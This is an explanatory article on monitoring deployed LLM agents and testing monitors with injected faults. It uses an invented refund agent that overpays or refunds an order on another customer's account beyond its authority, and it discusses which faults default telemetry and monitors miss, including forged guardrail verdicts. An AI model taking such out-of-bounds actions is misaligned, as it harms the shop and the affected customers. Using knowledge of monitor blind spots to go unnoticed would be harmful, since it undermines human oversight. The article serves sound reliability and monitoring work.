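# Choosing monitoring signals for deployed LLM agents, and what injected-fault tests can and cannot show

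## Agents, their telemetry, and what counts as a fault

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses each step towards a goal and ordinary software carries out those steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and move money. An agent can fail like any networked program, when a service goes down or slows, but it can also fail when every component is working, because the model made a bad decision. Operators learn about both kinds of failure mostly through telemetry, the data a running system emits about itself.

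Operators cannot keep and read all of an agent's telemetry, so they choose signals to monitor. A signal is one quantity or record, such as the duration of a tool call or the text of a model's decision. A monitor is anything that reads signals and raises an alarm. It can be a threshold, a statistical model, a fixed check, a second language model, or a person. One way to choose signals is to inject faults. An engineer deliberately breaks something at a known place and time, then observes which signals change enough for a monitor to detect (the fault's visibility). How well this works depends heavily on the kind of fault.

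### The agent loop and its trace

A language model on its own only turns text into text. To make an agent, a developer writes a program that calls the model in a loop. The program sends the model instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools, which are functions such as a database query or a payment request. The model returns either an answer or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns an answer or the program reaches a step limit. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for telemetry, describes an agent similarly in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, as a model with external tools that can plan and execute a task by itself.

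The three main forms of telemetry are logs, metrics and traces. A log is a timestamped record of one event, such as the acceptance of a refund. A metric summarizes many events numerically, such as refunds per hour or the distribution of response times. A trace records one run as a set of spans, each covering one timed step, such as a model call or a tool call. Practitioners writing for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) use metrics to raise alerts and traces to debug. They also warn against attaching session identifiers to metrics, because thousands of distinct values can crash the metrics server. An operator can therefore learn from a metric that refunds went wrong this hour, but needs the traces to find out which ones.

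As an invented example, an agent handles refunds for a web shop. A customer, logged in to account 88, writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The shop refunds damaged items at the price the customer paid. The kettle cost €48.00 less a 10 per cent discount, so the right refund is €43.20. The agent has one tool that looks up orders and one that issues refunds, and a fault-free run produces six spans.

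| Span | Start, duration | Status | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `invoke_agent` | 0.0 s, 6.2 s | no error | customer's message, account 88 | reply to the customer |
| 2. `chat` | 0.0 s, 1.6 s | no error | instructions, message, list of tools | request to look up order 4417 |
| 3. `execute_tool` (order lookup) | 1.6 s, 0.2 s | no error | order 4417 | account 88; kettle €48.00; mugs €22.00; discount 10% |
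| 4. `chat` | 1.8 s, 2.1 s | no error | conversation so far | request to refund €43.20 on order 4417 |
| 5. `execute_tool` (refund) | 3.9 s, 0.8 s | no error | order 4417, €43.20 | refund accepted |
| 6. `chat` | 4.7 s, 1.5 s | no error | conversation so far | message confirming €43.20 |

Each span also records the trace's identifier, its own identifier and its parent span's identifier. Here `invoke_agent` is the parent of the other five spans, the same tree that OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows for the coding assistant VS Code Copilot. A reader can use the identifiers and start times to reconstruct which operation called which, and in what order.

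### What the OpenTelemetry conventions record

An operator who follows OpenTelemetry's defaults gets this table without its last two columns. For a model call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the kind of operation and the provider, plus an error type if the operation ended in an error. It recommends token counts (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes), the name of the model that answered and the reason it stopped generating. A tool span carries the tool's name and an identifier for the call. Prompts, model outputs, tool arguments and tool results are opt-in, and under the conventions, instrumentation (the code that emits telemetry) should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default. The conventions also include metrics for the distributions of call duration and token use.

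OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are not yet final. Its notice *Moved* directs readers of the old pages to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that, as of 21 August, the new repository still labelled the conventions "Development" and had no official release. The repository covers planning steps and workflows as well as model and tool calls. It also defines a standard event for an evaluator's score, but OpenTelemetry does not perform the evaluation. According to Wang, the event that can hold chat history, inputs and outputs is still opt-in.

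Libraries do not all follow this default. The AI provider for Apache Airflow, a workflow scheduler, does. According to Apache Airflow's *Observability (OpenTelemetry tracing)*, it records only token counts, model identifier, latency, tool names and finish reason unless someone opts in to more. OpenAI's kit for building agents includes the inputs and outputs of tools and models in traces by default, according to its code on GitHub. *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation* (2026), a Python package, also writes prompts and completions to spans unless the operator switches this off. Two teams that both use tracing can therefore have very different evidence after an incident.

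*Agent Runtime Telemetry System* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) would require agent software to record the inputs, state and outputs of every span, and the parameters, results, status and retry count of every tool call. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working document without the standing of a standard, and it also recommends sampling and masking sensitive data. Its requirement conflicts with OpenTelemetry's default, which matters because some failures can be detected only from content.

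### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable systems have long distinguished between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. A fault may lie dormant until something activates it, and an error may spread through several components or disappear before anyone outside the system notices.

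The chain can then start again, since one component's failure is a fault for the component that depends on it. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* presents this sequence as fault, error, failure, and then the next fault. Suppose a database behind the payment service locks up. For the payment company, the lock is the fault and the unanswered request is the failure, while for the refund agent the unanswered request is the fault.

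The word "error" has two meanings here. In OpenTelemetry's fields, an error is an operation that ended badly, such as with a timeout or an exception. In the dependability sense, a wrong amount in the agent's conversation is also an error, but no error field will record it.

### Three ways for the refund to go wrong

Suppose first that the payment service does not respond. This is an operational fault, which means a fault in the systems around the model. The program gives up after 30 seconds, the refund span ends with the error type `timeout`, and the whole run takes 35.4 seconds. The model calls look healthy, and they are, since the model received a message about the timeout and wrote an apology. Even the `invoke_agent` span may end without an error, because the program did return a reply. The customer is left without her refund, or the agent might pay it twice if it tries again, because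 a timeout does not show whether the first payment went through.

The model can also make a mistake when the payment service works. In span 4, the model overlooks the discount and requests a refund of €48.00, which the refund tool pays as designed. This is a behavioural failure, in which every component worked but the model's own choice or statement was wrong. Durations and statuses match those of a healthy run, and token counts barely change. With content capture on, the wrong amount appears in the arguments of the refund call, and the information needed to catch it appears in the output of the order lookup two spans earlier. Neither span looks wrong on its own, so someone has to compare them and know that the discount applies.

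In a third run, the customer gives order number 4471, which her brother placed from account 93. The shop's rule allows the agent to refund only orders on the account of the customer it is talking to, but the refund tool accepts any order number. The agent looks up 4471, finds the same kettle at the same discount, and refunds €43.20 to her brother's card. The kettle was cracked, the amount is right, and both siblings are content, but the refund is still an out-of-bounds action, meaning one the agent had no authority to take, whether or not its task succeeded. What to call the fault is debatable. An engineer might blame the model's choice or the tool's failure to enforce the rule, but only the tool has an obvious repair.

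| Run | Abnormal spans without content | Difference visible in content | Outside knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment tool times out | refund span (30 s, `timeout`); `invoke_agent` (35.4 s) | apology in the last message | none |
| Model computes the wrong amount | none | €48.00 in the refund call | the rule on price paid |
| Agent refunds another account's order | none | account 93 in the order lookup | the rule on whose orders it may refund |

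The last column lists the references, meaning outside knowledge of what should have happened. To detect the timeout, an operator needs only the error field or the normal range of durations. For the other two runs, telemetry in OpenTelemetry's default form would contain no sign of a fault, so no monitor could detect one from it.

Published fault counts are little help in judging how often each kind of fault occurs. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) sampled 385 faults from 13,602 issues and code changes in 40 open-source agent projects. They sorted the faults into 34 types and recorded each one's symptom and root cause. The leading root causes were mismatches between data formats (28.0 per cent) and dependency drift (21.9 per cent), in which a library that the agent relies on changes. Weak error handling and thin logging often hid the cause. But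 the sample consists of problems that developers reported and fixed in code, and 234 of the 385 came from frameworks rather than finished applications. A refund of €48.00 instead of €43.20 would seldom appear in a project's issue tracker. Most of the 145 practitioners surveyed found that the taxonomy covered the faults they had met, though some asked for semantic failures to be added, a category that roughly fits the wrong refund.

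### Detecting, classifying and localising

A signal may help to detect that a run went wrong, classify the kind of fault, or localise it to the component or step where it began. The `timeout` on the refund span does all three, although it localises the fault only to the tool, not to anything inside the payment company. A monthly comparison of refunds with order totals would detect the €4.80 overpayment, but it could not show whether the order database returned a wrong price, the model miscalculated or the refund tool altered the amount. Each of these faults needs a different repair.

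Four measures recur in tests of detection.

- The detection rate is the share of faulty runs on which a monitor raises an alarm.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs on which it raises one.
- Precision is the share of alarms that point to a run that really was faulty.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen faulty run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

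Precision, unlike the other measures, depends on how rare faults are. If p is the share of runs that are faulty, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then precision equals pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 runs, of which 100 are faulty, and a monitor has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so its precision is about 15 per cent. If an engineer tests the same monitor on a set in which half the runs contain an injected fault, its precision is about 95 per cent.

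### Why recording everything is not an answer

Two of the three bad refunds show up in the content, which is a reason to keep all of it, but the stored volume grows much faster than the conversation. Each model call receives the conversation so far, so a trace that stores the full input of every call stores the early messages repeatedly. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 50 steps contains 50,000 tokens of conversation and 1,275,000 tokens of recorded input. Google Cloud's *Instrument generative AI applications* lists a limit of 256 KiB per log entry and recommends a separate storage bucket for prompts and responses, partly because customers can delete a single conversation from a bucket but cannot delete a single log entry. For production systems with high volume or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry similarly recommends keeping the content in external storage and putting a reference to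 it on the span.

Protecting privacy conflicts more directly with keeping evidence. Prompts and tool results contain names, addresses and sometimes credentials, and the practitioners at CNCF call redaction of the audit record "non-negotiable". But a filter that masks account numbers would remove the one detail in the trace that distinguishes the brother's order from the customer's own, unless it replaced each number with its own consistent placeholder.

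Someone then has to read the records, which would take about 830 hours for 10,000 refunds at five minutes a run. The CNCF practitioners, whose agents run hundreds of sessions a day, have software flag loops, high cost and tool errors, and people review only the flagged sessions. This is a sensible way to save time with agents that get stuck or overspend, and it would catch the payment timeout. It would not flag the €48.00 refund or the refund on order 4471.

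## How to measure whether a signal reveals a fault

A timeout on the refund span is easy to see, but it is usually harder to judge by eye whether a signal would reveal a fault. An operator may want to know whether a metric reported once a minute would show that a service is losing network packets, or whether one trace in a hundred is enough to show that a service has slowed down. Borges, Bauer and colleagues (2024) designed experiments to answer such questions in *Informed and Assessable Observability Design Decisions in Cloud-native Microservice Applications*. They studied not LLM agents but microservice applications, which consist of many small services that call one another over a network. Their definitions apply to any system that emits telemetry, though some of the assumptions behind them are less likely to hold for an agent.

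### Visibility, coverage and overall observability

In chaos engineering, engineers inject faults into a running system to find out whether it survives them. Borges and colleagues use the same technique to find out whether the telemetry reveals the faults. They put the system under a steady load, record a signal, inject a fault at a known moment and keep recording. They then score how well a detector can distinguish data recorded during the fault from data recorded during normal operation. If the score passes a threshold, the fault counts as visible in that signal.

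Let f be a fault, m a signal and d a detector. DF is the detector's scoring function, m_t stands for the observations of the signal over a period t, and α is the threshold. Fault visibility is then

v(f, m, d) = 1 if DF(m_t) > α, and 0 otherwise.

A score of 0 may mean that the signal is unsuitable for the fault, that the operator is sampling it too rarely, or that the detector is badly tuned.

Two further measures summarise these ones and zeros. Fault coverage is the share of the n collected signals in which a given fault is visible:

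FC(f, d) = [v(f, m₁, d) + v(f, m₂, d) + … + v(f, mₙ, d)] / n.

Overall fault observability is the share of the l injected faults that are visible in at least one signal:

OFO(d) = (number of faults with FC(f, d) > 0) / l.

Borges and colleagues advise developers to raise the overall figure, which makes sense because one good signal is enough for an alarm. Coverage is a poorer guide to which signals to keep, because adding a useless signal lowers it and a high value may only mean that several signals carry the same information.

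The group's tool, OXN, automates the experiments. An engineer describes each experiment in a single file that names the system, the load, the signals to collect and the controlled changes, called "treatments". A fault treatment breaks something while the system runs. OXN can suspend or kill a service, delay, drop or corrupt its network packets, or exhaust its computing resources. An instrumentation treatment changes what the system records, for example how often it reports a metric or what share of traces it keeps. Ordinary chaos engineering doesn't vary the telemetry. Because OXN does, an engineer can repeat the same fault under different recording settings and see which setting reveals it. For the refund agent, switching on the capture of prompts and tool arguments would be an instrumentation treatment.

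An engineer can break one service and measure signals from another. For example, they can slow down service A and watch the throughput of service B, which depends on it. The 2024 version of OXN handled metrics and traces but not logs.

### Three faults and three signals

Borges and colleagues tried the method on the OpenTelemetry project's demonstration web shop, which has 20 core services, and focused on the service that recommends products. They collected three signals: the CPU use of the whole system, sampled every five seconds; the duration of traces, of which the shop kept 1 per cent; and a counter of recommendations, reported once a minute. For each fault, they ran the shop for ten minutes with 50 simulated users and repeated each run ten times.

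Their detector was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. They trained it on part of the data, with the fault periods labelled, and tested it on the rest. The score is its accuracy on the test data. Because they balanced the data so that faulty and normal observations were equally common, guessing would score about 0.5. They set the threshold at 0.7.

| Injected fault | CPU use | Trace duration | Recommendations per minute | Fault coverage |
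|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service paused | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 3/3 |
| 15% of packets lost | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 1/3 |
| Network delay of 0–90 ms | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0/3 |

The paused service was visible in every signal, packet loss only in CPU use, and the delay in none, so overall fault observability was 2/3. The individual scores are more useful than the totals for deciding which signals to drop. CPU use alone would have given the same 2/3, so with these settings the other two signals did not increase the number of faults found. They might still have helped an engineer work out which service was at fault, but the measure does not count that.

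An accuracy of 0.7 is a low threshold for an alarm. If the classifier had the same error rate on normal observations as on those with a fault, it would flag 30 per cent of the normal ones, and nearly all its alarms would be false where faults are rare. "Visible" in this experiment means only that the signal carries some information about the fault, not that it is reliable enough to justify paging an engineer.

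### What better visibility costs

Borges and colleagues tried three instrumentation treatments to find the missing delay. They made the recommendation counter report more often (A), or raised the share of traces kept to 5 per cent (B) or 10 per cent (C). They then injected packet loss and delay again, and measured the affected services' CPU time. The scores below are for the signal that each treatment affects.

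| Change | Score on packet loss | Score on delay | Overall fault observability | Extra CPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: counter reports more often | 0.72 | 0.59 | 2/3 | 3.98% |
| B: 5% of traces kept | 0.58 | 0.77 | 3/3 | 3.05% |
| C: 10% of traces kept | 0.60 | 0.70 | 3/3 | 5.33% |

The faster counter made packet loss visible in another signal, but CPU use had already revealed that fault, so the overall figure did not change. Keeping more traces made the delay visible and raised the overall figure to 3/3, which includes the result for the paused service carried over from the first round. Borges and colleagues preferred keeping 5 per cent of traces because it achieved this with less CPU time than keeping 10 per cent. On these figures, an operator could monitor CPU use, keep 5 per cent of traces and do without the counter.

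The scores for delay should make a reader cautious, though, because the score fell from 0.77 to 0.70 when sampling rose from 5 to 10 per cent of traces, even though more traces contain more information. The most likely explanation is chance, either in which traces the shop kept or in how the classifier learned, and the paper reports averages over the ten runs without their spread. The formula also requires a score above 0.7, so 10 per cent sampling passed narrowly or not at all, and the rounded score doesn't show which. The conclusions also depend on the threshold. At 0.6, the original settings would already have revealed all three faults, because trace duration scored 0.61 on the delay. At 0.8, none of the three changes would have made the delay visible. A single pass or fail near the threshold is weak grounds for collecting a signal or dropping one, and an operator would do better to look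 at the scores and repeat the experiment.

In *Continuous Observability Assurance in Cloud-Native Applications*, Borges and Werner (2025) again find the delay fault hardly recognisable at 1 per cent sampling and more visible at 5 and 10 per cent. The CPU totals match those of 2024 to the hundredth of a second, so this does not independently confirm the earlier result. Each run has four minutes for the load to build up, two for the fault and four for recovery. A counter that reports once a minute gives only about two readings during the fault, which helps to explain why it was so poor at showing packet loss.

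CPU time also understates the resources that tracing uses. Legler, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Service-Level Energy Modeling and Experimentation for Cloud-Native Microservices*, extended OXN to estimate energy use, including that of the network and storage. Raising trace sampling from 1 to 50 per cent increased the whole application's energy use by 47 per cent, mostly because of traffic to and from the database that stored the traces. Counting only CPU and memory would have missed up to 63 per cent of the energy used by supporting services such as monitoring. By contrast, collecting metrics every 5 seconds instead of every 60 added 2.4 per cent. The exact percentages are uncertain because the network and storage figures are estimated from the volume of data, and the factor for the network is extrapolated from older values. Still, the results give reason to doubt that option B would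 remain less resource-intensive than option A if network and storage were counted. An agent's traces are also larger than a web shop's if they contain every prompt.

### Evidence that something changed, and evidence of what went wrong

A visibility score measures whether a fault can be detected, not which kind of fault it is. In *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test by checking whether a system's logs contained evidence specific to the injected fault, such as a refused connection to the database or a timeout that named the slow service. Ordinary request records and status codes counted only if they explicitly reflected abnormal behaviour. Their fault signals rate is the share of injected faults that left such evidence.

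Tao and colleagues gave coding agents based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same 200 specifications for microservice applications. They deployed the applications the agents wrote and injected up to 13 kinds of fault into each one while it handled requests, for a total of 1,615 intended faults per model. The experiment is relevant to operators of other agents because the tools those agents call may be services of this kind.

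| Model | Systems that ran, of 200 | Fault signals rate, all intended faults | Rate in systems that ran | Rate on all intended faults with written guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 151 | 4.95% | 6.56% | 13.62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 154 | 6.32% | 8.28% | 7.31% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 136 | 13.99% | 20.62% | 16.53% |

The best reported result, 13.99 per cent, includes faults intended for systems that never ran and so could not have logged anything. Leaving those systems out raises the best result to 20.62 per cent, which is still low. The last column shows the results after the researchers gave the coding agents principles drawn from about 200 code changes that experienced engineers had made to diagnose and repair production failures. GPT-5.5 improved by almost nine percentage points and the other two by less than three.

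Across the three models, 408 of 4,845 intended faults (8.4 per cent) left specific evidence. The rate was highest for faults that produce an error message by themselves. It reached 27.45 per cent when a service the system depended on returned errors and 20.33 per cent when the researchers killed a service. It was 1.44 per cent for an overloaded processor and 1.26 per cent for a wrong clock. In one example, the logs kept recording successful requests while the clock was wrong. The €48.00 refund is a similar case.

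More logging did not help much. In a separate test, Tao and colleagues removed the logging and tracing statements from 1,223 pieces of existing code and asked the agents to restore them. The agents were better at finding the right places than at recording the right content. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to improve observability, it wrote 4.9 statements per piece of code instead of 2.1, but its F1 score for matching the original content fell from 0.36 to 0.26. This score combines precision with the share of the original content recovered.

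The runtime results do not show that coding agents do worse than people, because the researchers injected no faults into human-written systems. They also do not show that the other 91.6 per cent of faults were invisible in Borges and colleagues' sense, because Tao and colleagues examined only logs. They did so because the generated systems often had incomplete traces and metrics, or none. An overloaded processor that does not show up in the logs would probably be obvious in a metric of CPU use. The fault signals rate does not include healthy periods, so it does not measure how often the same log messages appear when nothing is wrong.

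### How soon a detector notices

Neither visibility nor the fault signals rate measures how long it takes to notice a fault. If the refund agent began to ignore discounts on Monday, an alarm that afternoon would be much more useful than one at the end of the month. Records of past incidents are a poor source for this delay. Gaikwad (2026) points out in *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection in Large Language Model Serving* that nobody knows independently when a production incident began, and that undetected faults leave no trace in the records. An engineer who injects faults knows when each one began and how many there were to find.

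The document and its companion on procedures, *Benchmarking Methodology for Output Behavior Fault Detection in Large Language Model Serving* (2026), are Internet-Drafts proposed by one independent author, and both expire in February 2027. They contain no measurements, but they spell out, for systems that serve language models, several conditions that Borges and colleagues left open.

Gaikwad tests the whole monitoring system and holds the language model constant. A fault is a deliberate shift in a rate that the monitoring system tracks, such as the share of requests that the model refuses or the share of answers that the supplied documents do not support. Two faults that shift the same rate equally count as the same fault, whatever their cause. Detection latency is the time from the start of the injection (fault onset) to the first alarm that the engineer can attribute to the fault. "Detection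 coverage" is the share of injected faults that raised an alarm. It is close to the detection rate but differs from the fault coverage of Borges and colleagues, which is a share of signals.

A monitor can achieve a short latency by raising alarms constantly. Gaikwad therefore requires anyone who publishes a latency to also publish the number of false alarms under the same settings, and to count the faults the monitor missed. Latency also depends on traffic. A monitor that needs 200 refunds to establish that the average amount has risen will take an hour in a shop that makes 200 refunds an hour, and ten days in one that makes 20 a day. In the draft, Gaikwad therefore asks for tests at four or more levels of load.

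Where a monitor reads its data also affects which faults it can detect. Suppose an injected fault raises the share of unsafe answers by ten percentage points at the model, but a filter removes most of them, so a monitor placed after the filter measures a rise of only two. Gaikwad calls this boundary masking and defines it as one minus the ratio of the observed shift to the injected one, here 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The program around an agent can also mask faults. If the refund agent's program silently retries a failed payment and the second attempt succeeds, a monitor that reads only the final replies will miss the failure, although the tool spans record it. The retry delays the customer by only a few seconds, but the operator gets no early warning that the payment service is failing.

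The draft also specifies at least 20 trials for every combination of fault, size and load. Even a monitor that caught the fault in all 20 trials could have a true detection rate as low as 86 per cent, using a one-sided 95 per cent confidence limit. Smaller tests can show that a signal is promising, but they cannot establish that a monitor will rarely miss a fault.

### The premises, tried on an agent

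An experiment of this kind supports a choice of signals only under certain premises:

- the injected faults are representative of those that will occur
- the engineer knows when each fault begins
- normal running is stable enough for a fault to stand out
- the detector stays the same
- the engineer can switch the fault on without changing anything else.

For a paused service in a test environment, these are reasonable. The refund agent strains every one of them.

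Overall fault observability is the share of injected faults that the monitoring reveals, so it depends on which faults are on the list. Suppose an operator of the refund agent injects a payment timeout, a crash of the order lookup and a slow database, and monitors only durations and error fields. All three faults could well be visible, for a score of 3/3. If she adds the refund that ignores the discount and the refund on another customer's order, the score drops to 3/5 although the monitoring is the same. As a partial remedy, Borges and Werner suggest turning each past incident into a repeatable fault treatment. This ties the list to experience and ensures that engineers can still see faults they once had trouble finding. But Borges and Werner had no real incident data for their own demonstration, and a list built from incidents leaves out whatever nobody noticed. Recreating an agent's wrong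 decision is also harder than recreating a network delay, because a planted mistake may look different from a natural one.

The time of onset is clear when an engineer stops the payment service, but less clear when she corrupts the price that the order lookup returns. The corrupted price enters the trace at span 3, the model may act on it at span 4, and the refund goes out at span 5. If the model doesn't use the price, the fault stays dormant and a refund monitor has nothing to detect. In an agent that keeps notes between conversations, a false note might cause its first wrong refund days after the injection. A detection latency therefore means little unless the tester says whether it was measured from the injection, the wrong decision or the harm.

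An agent's normal behaviour varies a good deal more than that of a web shop under constant load. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, running each configuration ten times on the same 500 software problems. The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between a configuration's best and worst repetitions. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, to zero did not remove the variation. One agent at zero temperature solved between 19.8 and 25.2 per cent of the problems, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Under the rule in Gaikwad's draft, any shift smaller than two standard deviations is indistinguishable from ordinary variation, so a fault that lowered this agent's success rate by three points would go undetected.

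The text of a run is even less stable. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and then reached different solutions. A monitor that compared a run's wording with that of an earlier healthy run would raise an alarm nearly every time.

Some signals vary less than others when an agent repeats the same task. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so the variation came from the models. To compare the order of tool calls in two runs, he divided the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other by the length of the longer sequence, then subtracted the result from one.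 For example, if an agent looks up an order once before refunding it in one run and twice in another, the two runs score 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The average over all pairs of runs was 0.87. Agreement between the arguments of the calls averaged 0.69, and the final replies matched exactly in fewer than 5 per cent of cases.

Tool order would thus make a steadier baseline than arguments or text. It was also more informative in Yagubyan's tests. Agents completed 90.2 per cent of runs correctly where tool order was most consistent and 61.2 per cent where it was least consistent, while variation in arguments had no significant relation to success. Yagubyan calls variation in arguments benign, which is plausible for the wording of a search or the format of a date, but not for the refund agent. That agent calls the same tools in the same order whether the refund is right or wrong. The fault is in an argument,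 the €48.00, and arguments are the less stable signal. His study was small and used models that are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. An operator would need to measure consistency on her own agent, with many healthy runs of each kind of task, before injecting any faults.

It is difficult to keep the detector the same when it is a language model. In the draft, Gaikwad tells testers to freeze the monitoring system, record the version of any model that acts as a judge, and start a new series of tests after any change to the thresholds, the sampling or the judge. This is feasible for a week of testing, but over a year a provider may replace the judge's model and engineers will adjust thresholds to reduce false alarms. Each change makes the old results less reliable. Reviewers of flagged runs also change as they learn what to look for or tire of false alarms.

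A related difficulty is that the classifier in the web-shop experiment was trained on labelled examples of the same faults it then had to find. An operator has such examples for faults she can inject, but few or none for an agent's own mistakes, and a detector trained without them may miss a difference that is present in the signal. The visibility scores are best read as measuring what a detector can find after training on labelled examples of the fault.

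The hardest premise to satisfy is that nothing else changes. A network delay doesn't change the shop's code, but an agent may respond to the same delay by calling another tool, trying again or apologising, which changes the length, cost and wording of everything that follows. These changes are real consequences of the fault, so a monitor may legitimately use them. The problem is changes that come only from the way the fault was injected. For example, if an engineer causes wrong refunds by adding "ignore discounts" to the agent's instructions, a model judge that reads the instructions could score perfectly by finding that phrase, which no natural failure would put in the trace.

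An injection tool can leave marks that a real fault would not. The fault injector in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) annotates the affected span as faulted. This helps with debugging, but a monitor that read the annotation could report the fault without detecting any of its effects. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark, AgentChaosBench, that strips labels and injection data from the traces before diagnosis. Under Gaikwad's draft, any test in which the injection equipment notified the monitor would be invalid. Removing labels does not remove every side effect, and which ones remain depends on where the fault enters. Some of the tools listed in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) alter the model's responses, while others interfere with tool calls or with messages between agents.

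## Where and how faults are injected into an agent

Chaos engineering started at Netflix, whose program Chaos Monkey shuts down servers at random. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) explains that the purpose is to make sure the rest of the system can start new servers by itself. *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) called the method largely unexplored for groups of LLM agents, but several fault injectors for agents now exist.

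Nearly all fault injectors work at boundaries, the points where data passes between a model, its tools, other agents and the software around them. An engineer can put an injector there without rewriting the agent. Zahra Seyedghorban and colleagues present their tool llmmas-otel in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*. They point out that these boundaries also matter most for tracing, so the same few lines of code can inject faults and record traces.

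### Five places to inject a fault

An operator is the change that an injector makes at a boundary. The table lists common operators, with an example of each kind for the refund agent. For the message examples, suppose the shop has one agent that checks orders and another that pays refunds.

| Boundary | Operators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | delay, error, timeout, empty or truncated reply, garbled characters | the model's reply breaks off before the refund amount |
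| Tool call | delay, error, missing tool, malformed, stale or slightly wrong result | the order lookup leaves out the discount |
| Message between agents | delay, loss, truncation, duplication, misrouting | the paying agent receives the same request twice |
| Guardrail | forged verdict | a check approves a refund on another customer's order |
| Memory | deletion or alteration of a stored note | the agent recalls a refund rule that the shop has dropped |

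No single tool covers the whole table. llmmas-otel can delay or break model calls and tool calls, and can delay, drop or shorten messages. AgentChaos works only on the HTTP traffic between the agent's program and the model's provider, so engineers can use it with many agent frameworks without changing any code. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* lists 65 settings. Forty-eight of them combine one of six faults (server error, timeout, empty reply, truncation, garbled characters or wrong format) with one of two targets (the model's text or its tool request) and one of four schedules. Under these schedules, the fault hits one call, every call, the first three calls, or each call with a probability of 30 per cent. Eight more settings imitate compound faults, and nine vary the fault's position.

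A guardrail is a check that allows or blocks a request or an action. The injector behind AgentChaosBench, the benchmark in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, can override a guardrail's verdict or send a task to the wrong agent. Memory has had the least attention. Seyedghorban and colleagues plan to add memory faults, and Iannillo (2025), in *ChaosLLM*, also leaves memory for later work. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, define 15 fault types for groups of agents and inject them by rewriting responses, rerouting messages or changing an agent's prompt. Changing the prompt is one way to induce a wrong choice, and inducing a wrong choice realistically is harder than breaking a tool.

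Engineers also have to decide whether to inject a cause or its symptom. *When Messages Go Wrong*, a study of communication faults by Jinhao Zhou and colleagues, compared the two. In 3,600 runs, the researchers caused faults in the lower layers of the network, such as lost packets and reset connections. In 36.0 per cent of these runs, the agents received their messages without any of the tracked symptoms. A fixed network delay led to a late message in 58.3 per cent of runs and a timeout in the rest. Injecting the lost or late message directly is much more efficient, and Zhou and colleagues did so in their main experiment. But this sort of test cannot show how often a real network fault would reach the agent, and a monitor that reports the resulting timeout does not identify which network fault would have caused it.

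### One injection, step by step

Suppose an engineer wants to know what happens when the order lookup loses the discount on order 4417. With llmmas-otel, the experiment would go roughly as follows.

1. The engineer marks the order lookup in the agent's code as a boundary. From then on, every lookup passes through an interceptor, a piece of code that can read and change what goes through it.
2. She runs the refund task with no fault and keeps the trace for comparison.
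3. She writes a rule with an activation condition, such as "the first lookup of order 4417", and an operator that changes the discount in the tool's response from 10 per cent to zero. She has to write this operator herself, because the tool faults that come with llmmas-otel are delays, errors and malformed output.
4. She runs the same task again. When a call meets the condition, the interceptor lets the real tool run, changes the response and passes it on to the agent.
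5. The injector records what it changed and when.

The agent then refunds €48.00, overpaying by the same €4.80 as when the model overlooked the discount. In that case, the refund didn't match the order lookup in the trace. Here the two match, so a fixed check that compares the two spans would pass, and the engineer would need the order database to find the error. Corrupting a tool's result is therefore a poor substitute for a model's own mistake.

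The trace from step 2 is a fair comparison only if the fault-free run also passes through the interceptor. Otherwise a monitor might detect the few milliseconds that the interceptor adds rather than the fault. MCP-Injector, from *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), has a null operator for this purpose that passes every response on unchanged. Zhou and colleagues use a similar do-nothing operation. MCP-Injector works on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, and uses a fixed random seed so engineers can repeat the same schedule of faults.

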